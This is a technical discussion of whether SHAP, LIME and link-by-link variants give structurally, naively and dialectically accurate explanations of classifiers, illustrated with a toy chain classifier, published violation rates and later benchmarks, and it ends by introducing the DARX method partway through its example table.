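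## Structural descriptive accuracy: do the stated relations exist in the model?

An explanation can get every sign right and still misrepresent how a classifier reached its answer. For the all-plus input of the toy classifier, an explanation that lists n as a reason for e = + and s as a reason against it passes both the naive and the dialectical test. Yet it wrongly suggests that the classifier weighs the news against the share price, when in the chain the news affects e only through c.

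Structural descriptive accuracy rules this explanation out by requiring every stated relation to be a direct dependency in the model. Let SD be the structural description, written as a set of pairs. Albini and colleagues count a relational unipolar explanation ⟨R, C, x⟩ as structurally accurate if

$$R\subseteq SD$$

and a relational bipolar explanation if

$$R_+\cup R_-\subseteq SD$$

Checking structural accuracy only requires comparing two lists, without running the classifier. Signs don't affect the result, so an explanation that wrongly presents h as a positive reason for c passes. The input doesn't affect it either, so a copy of the whole structural description would pass as an explanation of any output. The listed pairs also don't have to relate to the class being explained. Someone who asked why c is + could get the answer (s, e), which is a real link but has nothing to do with c.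 Structural accuracy is therefore of little use without one of the other two notions.

### Where the structural description comes from

The structural description of a chain is the set of connections between its classifiers. In the toy chain, d, h and n feed into c, and s and c feed into e.

Under the definition, a variable's parents must completely determine its evaluation, but the list can include more parents than necessary. If the first classifier also received s and ignored it, the list could still include (s, c). An explanation that cited the share price as a reason for the drop in confidence would then pass.

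For a Bayesian network classifier, the parents are the Markov boundary, which normally consists of the variables with arrows into the class, the variables the class has arrows to, and any other variables with arrows into those. Suppose that infection can cause fever, that fever can cause sweating, and that a recent vaccination can also cause fever. If the class is infection, its Markov boundary consists of fever and vaccination. Vaccination is included, although no arrow connects it to infection, because a patient with a fever is less likely to have an infection if she was recently vaccinated. Sweating is evidence of infection when we don't know whether she has a fever. Once we know that she does, sweating doesn't change the probability of infection, so an explanation that cites it is structurally inaccurate.

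With a single class and no impossible combinations of features, the Markov boundary contains exactly the features that the classifier's probabilities depend on for at least one input. If the probability of infection never changes with sweating while the other features stay fixed, sweating is uninformative given the others. If it does change for some values of the other features, any set of features that makes the rest uninformative must include sweating.

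Albini and colleagues state that SHAP and LIME can in general satisfy structural accuracy only if the structural description includes every pair of a feature and a class, as it does for naive Bayes. With a single class, interventional SHAP can satisfy it even if the description leaves out features that the function never uses, because exact calculation gives those features zero. It would therefore leave out sweating. Conditional SHAP would include sweating, because learning that a patient is sweating raises the expected probability of infection whenever her temperature is still unknown. LIME would probably include it too, because of random error in its sample.

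### Independence from naive accuracy

Four pairs from the toy chain show that neither notion implies the other.

| Pair | Effect of switching the first variable alone | In the structural description |
|---|---|---|
| (n, c) | P(c = +) falls from .60 to .35 | yes |
| (n, e) | P(e = +) falls from .60 to 0 | no |
| (d, c) | none | yes |
| (d, e) | none | no |

The pair (d, c) fails the naive test because that test covers a single input, while the structural description covers all inputs. The first classifier does use d, but switching d would change P(c = +) only if the news were good.

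The pair (n, e) is possible only because of the intermediate class. If all the parents of e were features, they would determine e completely, so changing any other feature could not alter it. Therefore, in a classifier without intermediate classes, every pair that passes the naive test is in the structural description.

### Why plain SHAP and LIME fail on chains

For e, SHAP and LIME produce the pairs (s, e), (d, e), (h, e) and (n, e), but only (s, e) is in the structural description. Neither method can produce (c, e), because c is not an input to the classifier as a whole.

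A method would pass only if it gave exactly zero to d, h and n. It would then omit the only feature whose change would turn e from + to −. Keeping only the strongest feature on each side does not help, because the strongest positive feature is n. If the last classifier in a chain takes only other classes as inputs, only an explanation with no features passes.

One can object that SHAP scores are not claims about direct links. SHAP assigns n a number, which Albini and colleagues turn into the pair (n, e) and then require to be a direct dependency. "The bad news contributed to the external event" is true of the chain, just as "smoking shortens lives" is true even though smoking does so through disease. Causation researchers distinguish total effects from direct ones and use both. The definition of a relational explanation also requires only that the first variable in a pair have a role in determining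 the second, and n has a role in determining e.

The objection is right that (n, e) is coarse rather than false. A weaker criterion could separate coarse pairs from false ones by accepting any pair that a path in the structural description connects. It would accept (n, e), as well as (d, e) and (h, e), which the naive test excludes anyway, and it would reject (s, c). Interventional SHAP, calculated exactly, always meets this criterion, because a feature with no path to a class can't affect that class. Conditional SHAP can fail it, because it can credit s for c when s and n are correlated.

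But coarse explanations can leave out what a person needs to contest an output. Suppose an analyst knows from a recent survey that consumer confidence has not dropped. If she is told only that the bad news is evidence for an external event, she has nothing to object to, since the news really is bad. If she is told that the bad news is evidence for a drop in confidence, which in turn is evidence for an external event, she can point out the mistake. Correcting c to − lowers P(e = +) from .60 to 0. A loan applicant who can change only her own features, not the lender's intermediate estimates, loses less from a coarse explanation.

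Nobody has yet tested how much people gain from seeing the relations. Albini and colleagues leave this to future work because such a test would require participants who can appreciate the model's structure.

### SHAP and LIME, link by link

Albini and colleagues also define variants of SHAP and LIME that satisfy structural accuracy by construction. The procedure starts with the classes whose parents are all features. It treats each class and its parents as a small classifier, applies SHAP or LIME to it, and assigns the resulting values to the links. It then repeats these steps for classes whose parents are all features or already processed classes, until no class remains.

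For the toy input, the first round explains c in terms of d, h and n, and the second explains e in terms of s and c. The SHAP column below contains the published values, and using a uniform background over each small classifier's inputs reproduces them. The LIME values come from the default weights described earlier, and the last column is for comparison with a method discussed below.

| Link | SHAP | LIME | Credit as a flow |
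|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | +.04 | +.13 | +.03 |
| h → c | −.19 | −.35 | −.05 |
| n → c | +.18 | +.45 | +.25 |
| s → e | −.19 | −.38 | −.20 |
| c → e | +.31 | +.62 | +.23 |

All five links are in the structural description, and all but the link from d to c also have the sign that dialectical accuracy requires. Learning d raises the expected P(c = +) by .075 if nothing else is known and by .0875 if only h is known, but makes no difference once n is known. Weighting the two increases by 1/3 and 1/6 gives d an attribution of +.04, although switching d has no effect at this input. Computing attributions along the model's own links excludes links that don't exist, but each small classifier has the same averaging problem as the large one.

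The published +.31 for the link from c to e also depends on the background. A uniform background sets c to + in half of the cases, but the first classifier outputs + for five of the eight combinations of d, h and n. If the background uses that frequency instead, the value falls to +.23. An analyst who applies SHAP to the later links of a chain therefore has to decide whether the background for a class variable should match what the earlier classifiers produce.

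The SHAP values on successive links in a path cannot be combined. Those on the links into c add up to .0375, the gap between the actual and the average P(c = +), while those on the links into e add up to .1125, the corresponding gap for e. The link from h to c has the largest SHAP value of the three links into c, but h makes no difference to e at this input.

Small classifiers also need fewer calculations. Twenty features have more than a million coalitions, but if they feed four intermediate classes in groups of five, and those four classes determine the final one, there are only 4 × 32 + 16 = 144. This approach requires access to the parts of the model, since someone has to run the second classifier with values of c that the first did not supply.

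### Shapley Flow

Shapley Flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg proposed in 2021, also assigns credit to links. According to Albini and colleagues, it uses a causal model as its structural description, which prevents features that the model doesn't use from receiving credit. It handles only one class variable, and its weights measure a flow through the whole graph rather than the influence of one variable on the next.

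In the toy chain, with e as the only output, each feature has a single route to e. If credit works as a flow, each feature's whole Shapley value for e travels along that route, and the link from c to e carries the combined credit of d, h and n. The last column of the table shows the resulting values. The credits on the two links into e add up to .034, as do the SHAP values for e, so the flow preserves local accuracy.

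The link-by-link value of −.19 for the link from h to c measures how strongly the healthy housing market counted against a drop in confidence, which is useful for someone inspecting the first classifier. The flow of −.05 measures how much of the final output for e passed through that link. If h could change the probability of c but never its resulting value, the flow would be zero but the link-by-link value would not. Both approaches give the link from d to c a positive value, so neither is naively accurate here.

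A causal model can also contain relations that the classifier does not compute. Bad news may depress a company's share price, so a causal graph could include an arrow from n to s. The toy chain takes both as inputs and calculates neither from the other, so its structural description does not include that pair.

### Behaviour or mechanism

For explanations that list only features, the definitions of naive and dialectical accuracy depend only on the probabilities that the classifier gives for various inputs. Anyone who can run the classifier can therefore check them without looking inside it, even though Albini and colleagues present descriptive accuracy as a matter of a model's inner workings. The same is true of the deletion-based scores they criticise. Checking the relational versions requires a little more access, because testing a relation (c, e) means setting c directly.

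Structural accuracy can distinguish two classifiers with identical outputs. The toy classifier returns exactly the same probabilities whether it is a single table or a chain. As a table, it looks up both c and e from the features, so its structural description has links from features to classes but none from c to e.

| Explanation of e = + | Single table | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| (s, e) and (n, e) | structurally accurate | inaccurate |
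| (s, e) and (c, e) | inaccurate | structurally accurate |

This conflicts with implementation invariance, an axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for neural networks in 2017. Under this axiom, two networks that give the same output for every input must receive identical attributions, even if they work differently inside. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the input features, and that this definition doesn't refer to implementation.

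The axiom has appeal for people affected by decisions. If two lenders would treat every possible applicant identically, it seems odd for only one to tell an applicant that her income counted against her. A programmer who stored a chain's outputs in a table to save time would also change which explanations are accurate, without changing any decisions.

Albini and colleagues call the requirement partly questionable. They think two internally different classifiers are rather unlikely to have exactly the same outputs, and they argue that seeing internal differences can help with debugging. The first point is weak, because anyone can turn a small discrete chain into a table, and swapping two hidden neurons in a neural network, along with their connections, never changes its outputs.

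The debugging argument is stronger. Suppose analysts find that the toy classifier overestimates how much bad news hurts consumer confidence and correct the values of c. The correction carries over to e in the chain, but in the single table the values of e are stored separately and remain wrong. An engineer who believed that c determined e would therefore leave the error in place.

Much of the conflict between implementation invariance and structural accuracy is about which models count as equivalent. If someone sets c to − by hand and leaves the features at +, P(e = +) drops to 0 in the chain but stays at .60 in the table. Implementation invariance makes sense for people who can only supply inputs, because the two versions are equivalent for them. Structural accuracy makes sense for people who can change or override parts of the model, since they can make the versions behave differently.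 A document could satisfy both requirements by giving the same feature attributions for both versions and adding a separate diagram of each one's links. The requirements conflict when feature attributions themselves are judged by structural accuracy, as in the verdict on plain SHAP and LIME.

Structural and behavioural accuracy also don't conflict in a Bayesian network with a single class variable and no impossible inputs. The Markov boundary then depends only on the classifier's output probabilities, so structural accuracy depends only on behaviour. Mechanism matters only when the network has intermediate variables.

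### Structural descriptions of neural networks

Albini and colleagues did not test neural networks, but they suggest future work on chained networks and on methods that extract causal models from classifiers. In a chain, the connections between networks could serve as the structural description. For a single network, the most literal candidate is its internal connections.

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) showed that some feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through layers of neurons in one direction, are equivalent to graphs of arguments. Each neuron is an argument, and each connection is a support if its weight is positive or an attack if its weight is negative. An argument's strength equals its neuron's activation, the number the neuron passes on. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues,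 2020) also proposed explanations that reflect a network's deep structure.

A literal structural description is too large to be much help. Potyka concedes that the networks are still hard to understand because they are large and dense. A fully connected network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons has over 190,000 connections. A structurally accurate explanation could include any of these connections, but no direct statement about how an input affects the output.

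*SpArX* (2023), by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, reduces the network before turning it into a graph of arguments. The method groups neurons in the same hidden layer that have similar activations, and merges each group into one neuron. To measure how much this distorts the inside of the network, researchers compare each original neuron with its replacement. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, use a measure of structural unfaithfulness that amounts to

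$$\sum_{x'}\pi_{x'}\sum_{G}\sum_{v\in G}\bigl(a_{x'}(v)-a_{x'}(G)\bigr)^2$$

where x′ runs over the cases in a dataset, π gives more weight to cases close to the one under explanation, and G runs over the groups in all layers. The activation of an original neuron v is a(v), and that of the merged neuron is a(G). A value of zero means that every merged neuron behaves exactly like all the neurons it replaced.

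Unfaithfulness, unlike structural descriptive accuracy, is a matter of degree and compares activations rather than links. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and one connects to a later neuron with weight +3 while the other connects to it with weight −2. Kim and Lee add outgoing weights when they merge neurons, so the merged neuron's connection has weight +1. All the activations are unchanged and the unfaithfulness is zero, but a reader sees one weak support where the network has a strong support and a fairly strong attack.

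The merging also introduces errors, which accumulate from layer to layer. To limit them, Kim and Lee compress one layer at a time and recalculate the activations before grouping the next. They tested this on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, compressing layer by layer instead of all at once reduced the structural error from .434 to .408, or about 6%, and the output error from .0131 to .0104, or about 21%. (They report 26%, which is the reduction divided by the new figure.) At least on this dataset, matching the outputs more closely brought a much smaller improvement inside the network.

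In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) scored the influence of each neuron and each connection on the output before and after merging, on four datasets. They averaged the original scores within each group to make them comparable with the scores after merging. At 20% sparsification, 58% to 88% of the ten highest-scoring neurons, depending on the dataset, were still in the top ten. For connections, the range was only 25% to 31%.

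Connections also moved by an average of about 30% of the ranking's length at every level of sparsification. Two random orderings would differ by about a third, so the ranking of connections was close to chance on this measure. This is hard to reconcile with the correlations between the old and new scores, which were mostly between .7 and .9, and Peacock and colleagues acknowledge the apparent contradiction. The comparison with neurons is also inexact, because the connection scores were approximate Shapley values from networks with at most ten neurons per layer, while the neuron scores were gradients from networks with up to a hundred.

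## How often SHAP and LIME violate the three notions

Small examples prove that SHAP and LIME can violate each notion, but not that they often do so on trained classifiers. Albini and colleagues measured this on seven datasets. For each dataset they trained a classifier and explained its output for 100 inputs with both methods, counting every feature with a non-zero weight as a positive or negative reason. For each notion and each input they calculated

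$$\frac{\text{number of reasons that violate the notion}}{\text{number of reasons}}$$

and then averaged over the inputs.

Three of the datasets concern credit: German (loan applications), HELOC (home-equity credit lines) and LC (loans from Lending Club). Shuttle is the control-mode dataset from the paper's user study, and California contains house prices. Insurance and Child come from a public repository of Bayesian networks.

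| Dataset | Classifier | SHAP: naive | SHAP: structural | SHAP: dialectical | LIME: naive | LIME: structural | LIME: dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | naive Bayes | 0% | 0% | 16.43% | 0% | 0% | 17.14% |
| German | naive Bayes | 0% | 0% | 54.56% | 0% | 0% | 49.55% |
| California | tree-augmented naive Bayes | 0% | 0% | 16.75% | 0% | 0% | 16.75% |
| Insurance | chain of Bayesian networks | 0% | 67.07% | 78.77% | 59.56% | 89.26% | 93.07% |
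| Child | chain of Bayesian networks | 0% | 70.97% | 75.35% | 63.74% | 89.59% | 91.16% |
| HELOC | chain of tree-based classifiers | 51.77% | 100% | 94.42% | 62.21% | 100% | 97.87% |
| LC | chain of tree-based classifiers | 16.19% | 100% | 94.47% | 72.95% | 100% | 98.57% |

The percentages are shares of reasons. One bad reason makes an explanation inaccurate, so the share of inaccurate explanations is higher. On Shuttle, which has six features, about two thirds of SHAP explanations would contain at least one dialectical violation if violations were independent.

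The violation percentages count every non-zero weight equally, however small. In SHAP's explanation of the toy input, two of the four reasons (50%) fail the naive test, but they carry only about 15% of the total absolute weight. For LIME, they carry about 25%. The 51.77% for SHAP on HELOC could consist mainly of very small weights or of some of the largest ones.

Albini and colleagues give no confidence intervals. For Shuttle, 100 inputs with six features make at most 600 reasons, which implies a standard error of at least 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between 16.43% and 17.14% could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the gap between 0% and 60% on Insurance. The choice of classifiers is a bigger limitation, since the experiment included no neural networks and used tree-based classifiers only in chains.

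### Rates that follow from the classifier

On Shuttle, German and California, the rates of structural and naive violations are little evidence about SHAP or LIME, because a method that gave each feature a random number would also have 0% violations of both. Structural violations cannot occur on these datasets, since every feature is a direct input to the only class. Naive violations can hardly occur either. In a naive Bayes classifier with two classes and no zero probabilities, a feature that matters for any input matters for every input. In a tree-augmented one, it would take a coincidence for a feature to have no effect at a particular input.

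The 100% structural violation rates on HELOC and LC also seem to result from the design. They would arise if the class being explained received only other classes as inputs, because no statement linking a feature directly to that class could then be accurate.

Decision trees make dialectical violations very likely too. Suppose a feature has ten possible values, and a tree tests only whether it is above 5. For an input with the value 3, changing it to 2 or 4 leaves the probability unchanged. Dialectical accuracy requires every alternative value to change the probability, so the feature can't have a sign, even if changing it to 6 would have a large effect. Any method that lists many-valued features will score badly on such a classifier, which probably accounts for much of the 94% to 99% violation rates on HELOC and LC.

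Albini and colleagues write that LIME often violates naive accuracy while SHAP and the link-by-link variants do not. This is true of the five Bayesian classifiers but not of the two tree-based chains, where SHAP's violation rates are 51.77% and 16.19%.

Such violations can easily arise in trees. If a tree tests feature B only when feature A is true, changing B alone has no effect on an input where A is false. SHAP still gives B a weight, because B matters in the background cases where A is true. A Bayesian network classifier usually has no such conditional tests, and its probabilities shift at least slightly with every feature it uses. This difference doesn't fully explain SHAP's 0% violation rate on Insurance and Child, because a chain that passes on only resulting values can hide a feature's effect, as the toy chain does with h.

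### LIME's longer lists

LIME's violation rates on Insurance and Child are much higher than SHAP's, but the two methods may have made nearly the same number of accurate statements. Suppose LIME lists 100 reasons on Child. By its rates in the table, about 36 pass the naive test, 10.4 are in the structural description and 8.8 are dialectically accurate. If SHAP lists only the 36 that pass the naive test, then by its rates 10.5 are in the structural description and 8.9 are dialectically accurate. LIME's higher rates would then come almost entirely from its 64 additional reasons, which are about features with no effect.

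An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020), supports this reading. They built a chain of naive Bayes classifiers on the Child network and applied LIME and SHAP with default settings. LIME gave a non-zero weight to 95% of the pairs of a feature and an output class, and SHAP to 34%.

LIME's explanations therefore contain many more false statements than SHAP's, but no fewer true ones. Removing LIME's weakest reasons might bring it close to SHAP on these two datasets. This would help less on HELOC, where more than half of SHAP's own reasons fail the naive test.

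### Middle values in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes classifiers produced no naive violations but many dialectical ones, because some features had middle values, for which either sign is inaccurate. A sign can be accurate only when the feature's current value is the best or the worst one for the predicted class. The 2020 paper reports that this was true of 83.6% of features on Shuttle and 51.6% on German.

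A method that lists every feature must violate dialectical accuracy at least that often. The rates in the 2023 table are barely higher, at 16.43% for SHAP and 17.14% for LIME on Shuttle, and 49.55% for LIME on German. If the classifiers in the two papers were the same or very similar, as the closeness of the figures suggests, nearly all of these violations are signs on features that should have had none. Reversed signs were rare. Rago and colleagues found that LIME gave the accurate sign to 82.4% of the features on Shuttle and 50.1% on German, which leaves 1.2% and 1.5% with the opposite sign. SHAP reversed no signs on Shuttle.

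SHAP and LIME both have a violation rate of 16.75% on California, which fits this explanation. If both methods list every feature and the violations come from middle values, the rate depends on the inputs, not the method.

German has a high rate partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. In the 2020 paper, they divided the applicant's age and the loan amount into ten bins each and the loan's duration into nine, so most of these features' values were in the middle. Using fewer bins would have reduced the number of violations.

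SHAP's violation rate on German, 54.56%, is higher than LIME's, although SHAP probably made fewer false statements. In the 2020 experiment, SHAP gave exactly zero to 16.7% of the features and an accurate sign to only 38.2%. So 45.9% of its nonzero attributions (38.2/83.3) were accurate and 54.1% were violations, almost the same as the 2023 figure. SHAP seems to have given zero to many features that could have been given an accurate sign. These omissions do not count as violations, but they raise the violation rate because the same number of violations is divided by a smaller total.

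### The 2020 count of wrong signs

Rago and colleagues also counted violations of "dialectical monotonicity", an earlier form of dialectical accuracy, on nine classifiers.

| Dataset | Classifier | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | naive Bayes | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Votes | naive Bayes | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Parole | naive Bayes | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| German | naive Bayes | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| COMPAS | naive Bayes | 22.7% | 12.5% |
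| Car | naive Bayes | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Emotions | chain of naive Bayes | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| Child | chain of naive Bayes | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Asia | chain of naive Bayes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 2020 rates for Shuttle and German are less than half of those in the 2023 table, but the two sets of rates seem to use different units of counting. The 2020 figures come from a sample of 25,000 reasons for 250 inputs, or 100 per input. German has only 20 features, so the sample must have included the same feature several times for each input, presumably with different alternative values. If so, the 2020 rate is the chance that one randomly chosen change goes against the sign, while the 2023 rate is the chance that at least one possible change does. The sign for a middle value is right for some changes and wrong for others, so it counts as a full violation in the 2023 rate but only a partial one in the 2020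 rate.

The 2020 figure may be more useful to someone who wants to predict the effect of a change. On the German dataset, a user who trusted SHAP's signs would be wrong about one change in five. The 2023 rate of 54.56% does not mean that the signs are wrong for half of all changes, which would make them useless.

The gap on Child, where LIME's rate was 2.5% in 2020 and 91.16% in 2023, is too large for this explanation. Most of the features LIME listed probably had no effect on the class, so the 2020 count probably did not treat a change without effect as a violation.

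Votes, a dataset of 435 politicians' voting records, allows a cleaner test because all 16 features are binary. Every feature then has an accurate sign, and in a naive Bayes classifier both methods get all signs right unless there are estimation errors. LIME gave the accurate sign to 99.1% of the features, so the remaining 0.9% were due to sampling. SHAP gave the accurate sign to 78.8% and zero to 19.5%. If both values of each feature occur in the background data, exact SHAP values can't be zero for features that matter in such a classifier. These zeros must therefore come from the background data or the software's estimation method.

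### The link-by-link variants

Albini and colleagues also tested the variants that apply SHAP or LIME separately to each small classifier in a chain. These variants cannot violate structural accuracy. For the three classifiers without a chain, they would be the same as plain SHAP and LIME.

| Dataset | SHAP variant: naive | SHAP variant: dialectical | LIME variant: naive | LIME variant: dialectical |
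|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0% | 41.77% | 0% | 42.56% |
| Child | 0% | 21.18% | 0% | 21.18% |
| HELOC | 25.60% | 77.88% | 31.21% | 82.09% |
| LC | 0% | 52.26% | 0% | 57.63% |

LIME benefits the most, with its naive violations falling from about 60% to zero on Insurance and Child, and from 73% to zero on LC. Each small classifier contains only direct inputs, so LIME no longer has many irrelevant features to credit. The difference between SHAP and LIME also almost disappears, which suggests that the remaining dialectical violations have more to do with middle values and flat regions than with either method's formula.

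The variants' statements concern different pairs of variables, so the two tables are not directly comparable. On Child, the variant replaced statements such as "this symptom speaks for this output" with statements about neighbouring variables, which are more often accurate. The fall from 75.35% to 21.18% therefore does not mean that the variant corrected seven tenths of SHAP's false statements.

On HELOC, roughly a quarter of the SHAP variant's reasons still have no effect when changed alone, even within single links. Following the model's structure removes features that a small classifier never uses, but a tree may use a feature only on branches that the input doesn't take.

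### Errors of definition and errors of estimation

A violation can come from how the attribution is defined or from error in estimating it. Enough samples would remove an estimation error, but an error of definition remains even when the software computes the attributions exactly. The value of +.026 for d in the toy example is an error of definition, because it was computed from all sixteen coalitions. The results of the seven-dataset experiment combine both kinds of error.

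Exact interventional SHAP gives zero to features that a model never uses, so any other value for them comes from the estimation. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained spiking networks, whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses over time, to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. The connection weights could take only two or three values, including zero. Some pixels could not affect the output because all their connections to the hidden layer had weight zero.

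Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if the absolute value of its SHAP score exceeded a threshold, and then checked the pixel's connections.

| Samples | Computation time | Relevant pixels with only zero-weight connections |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 s | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 s | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 s | 36.95% |

The average rate is 47%. These statements violate naive accuracy and would also fail the weaker structural criterion, which accepts any pair connected by a path. The rate falls as the number of samples grows, as expected for an estimation error, but only by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

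The 47% is hard to interpret because Kar and colleagues do not state the threshold or the share of all pixels that lack a working connection. A very low threshold would label pixels "relevant" because of negligible noise. If half of all pixels lacked a working connection, a random selection would do about as badly as SHAP did.

The attributions also depend on the estimator. Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together in a regression, so noise from one feature can affect another feature's value. An estimator would give an unused feature exactly zero in any deterministic model if it added features one at a time and ran the model just before and after each addition with the same background case. It would not remove errors that come from how the values are defined, such as the weight of d.

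### Variation between SHAP runs

Estimation can also change which features look most important. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently rejects. One SHAP run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network and application ranks three different features highest: her savings, checking account and credit history.

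To find out how common this is, they ran SHAP five times for each input on four datasets and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each run drew a new background of 100 cases, a size SHAP's own tutorials often use. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers and ten features, the top feature of the neural network's explanations differed in 42.9% of the pairs, but on German credit and a diabetes dataset, the usual top feature kept its place in 96% to 97% of the runs. Explanations were sometimes unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

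On Give Me Some Credit, the variation should come almost entirely from the background. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP's budget of 1,024 was enough to cover them all, so each run gives exact Shapley values relative to its own 100 background cases. If the analyst wants a comparison with the whole training population, each small background introduces estimation error. There is no error if she wants a comparison with those 100 people, though few users would choose a comparison group at random.

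Replacing the background with a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but it also changed the comparison group. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features under each type of background with those from the full training background. The disagreement exceeded a reference level from randomly perturbed rankings in 89% of cases with cluster centres, but in only 6% with random backgrounds. An analyst who checked only whether repeated runs agree would therefore prefer cluster centres, even though they were the worse method.

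These figures do not measure how often explanations are descriptively inaccurate. Two runs can highlight different features and both be accurate, because none of the three notions requires a complete list. If two runs give the same feature opposite signs, at least one violates dialectical accuracy, but the rankings ignored signs, so the figures do not show how often this happens. Runs can also agree and all be inaccurate. In the earlier example with two binary features, every exact run with a uniform background would return the same wrong sign.

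### What LIME gets right in the limit

The same separation is possible for LIME, because closed-form results describe its coefficients without sampling error. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived such results for linear functions and found that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the function's gradient, so LIME identifies features that matter. They also found that poor settings can make LIME miss important features. The violation rates of Albini and colleagues would not count these misses, because an omitted feature is not treated as a reason.

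In their later analysis of LIME's default procedure for tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for linear functions LIME also ignores features that the function does not use. If LIME gives an unused feature in a linear model a nonzero coefficient, this is therefore an estimation error, and even a tiny one counts as a violation. The first stage of the toy classifier does not use s, but with 5,000 samples LIME would typically give s a coefficient of about ±.002, compared with −.35 for h. LIME's long lists on Insurance and Child probably contain many such errors, and a threshold slightly above the sampling error would remove them.

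The results are less favourable for models that divide the inputs into regions and give one output per region, as decision trees do. For these models, Garreau and von Luxburg found artifacts that can make LIME's explanations misleading and that remain however many samples LIME takes.

LIME's bins can produce such an error with a single feature. Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a tree gives class − a probability of .1 if the value is above .9 and .9 otherwise. For an input of .8, the tree predicts −. LIME's top bin runs from .75 to 1, and the average probability of − in that bin is .58, compared with .90 in the others. LIME therefore gives the feature a coefficient of −.32 and presents it as a reason against −, even though no other value of the feature would make − more probable. The error arises because the bin includes values above .9, while the input is below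 .9.

This is an error of definition that may contribute to LIME's high violation rates on HELOC and LC. It could also occur in the link-by-link variant, whose small classifiers are also tree-based.

### Faithfulness scores and other later tests

Benchmarks published since 2023 cover other models and use other criteria, so their scores can't substitute for the three violation rates. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares explanation methods on five metrics. One of them, Faithfulness Estimate, measures how well attributions match the changes in prediction caused by perturbing the features, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher is better.

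An explanation can score high on such a metric and still contain many violations. For the toy input, switching s alone raises the probability of e = + by .40, switching n alone lowers it by .60, and switching d or h alone leaves it unchanged. Counting decreases as positive, these changes have a correlation of .99 with SHAP's values and .95 with LIME's coefficients. Both explanations would look almost perfect, although half of their reasons fail the naive test. The large attributions dominate the correlation, and the small false ones hardly affect it.

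A dialectically accurate explanation can also get the worst possible Faithfulness Estimate score. Suppose switching each of three binary features lowers the probability by .1, .2 and .3 respectively. An explanation that gives them weights of +.3, +.2 and +.1 has the right signs, but the correlation between the weights and the drops in probability is −1. Faithfulness Estimate is therefore more informative about the relative sizes of attributions, which the three notions ignore, but less informative about whether each statement is true.

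*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports violation rates for SHAP and LIME, again under different criteria. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well. Averaged over such models, the violation rate for faithfulness was 6% for both methods on California house prices. On a wine-quality dataset with eleven correlated chemical features, it was 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. Violation rates were between 33% and 70% on a stricter-looking test of whether attributions respond proportionally, so the same explanations can seem mostly sound or mostly unsound depending on the criterion.

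Correlated features also caused problems in a simulation by two Bank of England employees, Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated 50,000 cases with 50 features from a linear rule, trained four types of model, and compared the feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the rule's coefficients. They repeated this 500 times. The rankings agreed almost perfectly when the features were independent, but typical agreement fell to between .3 and .8 when the features were mildly correlated (a median of about .20). However, the simulation compared the rankings with the rule that generated the data, not with the trained models. If a model relied on a correlated substitute for the true feature, an accurate explanation would name the substitute, and the simulation would count that explanation as wrong.

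The closest parallel to dialectical accuracy comes from language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied 116 features that an auxiliary network had extracted from a language model's internal activity. It altered the features inside the model and compared the effects with SHAP's values. For a linear classifier trained on the features, SHAP's values correlated at .26 with how much the features mattered, but their correlation with the direction of the effects was −.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights correlated with direction at .41.

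The contrast may come from the mismatch described earlier for missed payments. In a linear model, a SHAP value has the same sign as the feature's slope only when the feature is above its average. Interactions cannot explain the contrast, because a linear model has none.

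## Explanations built to satisfy the notions

Applying SHAP or LIME link by link rules out links that don't exist in the model, but it doesn't make the signs accurate. On HELOC, about 78% of the SHAP variant's reasons still violated dialectical accuracy. Albini and colleagues therefore also built a method that starts from the definitions and keeps only the statements that satisfy them. They call its output a dialectically accurate relational explanation, or DARX.

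### Testing every link

For a given input, the method has four steps.

1. Run the classifier, and record the resulting value of every class variable and its probability.
2. Take a link (V, W) from the structural description. Set V to each of its other possible values in turn, and recompute the probability of W's recorded value each time.
3. If every alternative lowers that probability, keep the link as a positive reason. If every alternative raises it, keep the link as a negative reason. Otherwise drop it.
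4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining links.

The result is structurally accurate because all candidates come from the structural description. It is dialectically accurate because step 3 filters them by the definition of dialectical accuracy, and naive accuracy follows from that. An empty explanation would also satisfy all three notions, but DARX is the fullest one that does, since it keeps every link that could pass the filter.

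For the all-plus input of the toy classifier, DARX keeps four of the five links.

| Link | Change | Probability of the target's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | d becomes − | stays at .60 | dropped |
| h → c | h becomes − | rises from .60 to 1 | negative |
| n → c | n becomes − | falls from .60 to .35 | positive |
| s → e | s becomes − | rises from .60 to 1 | negative |
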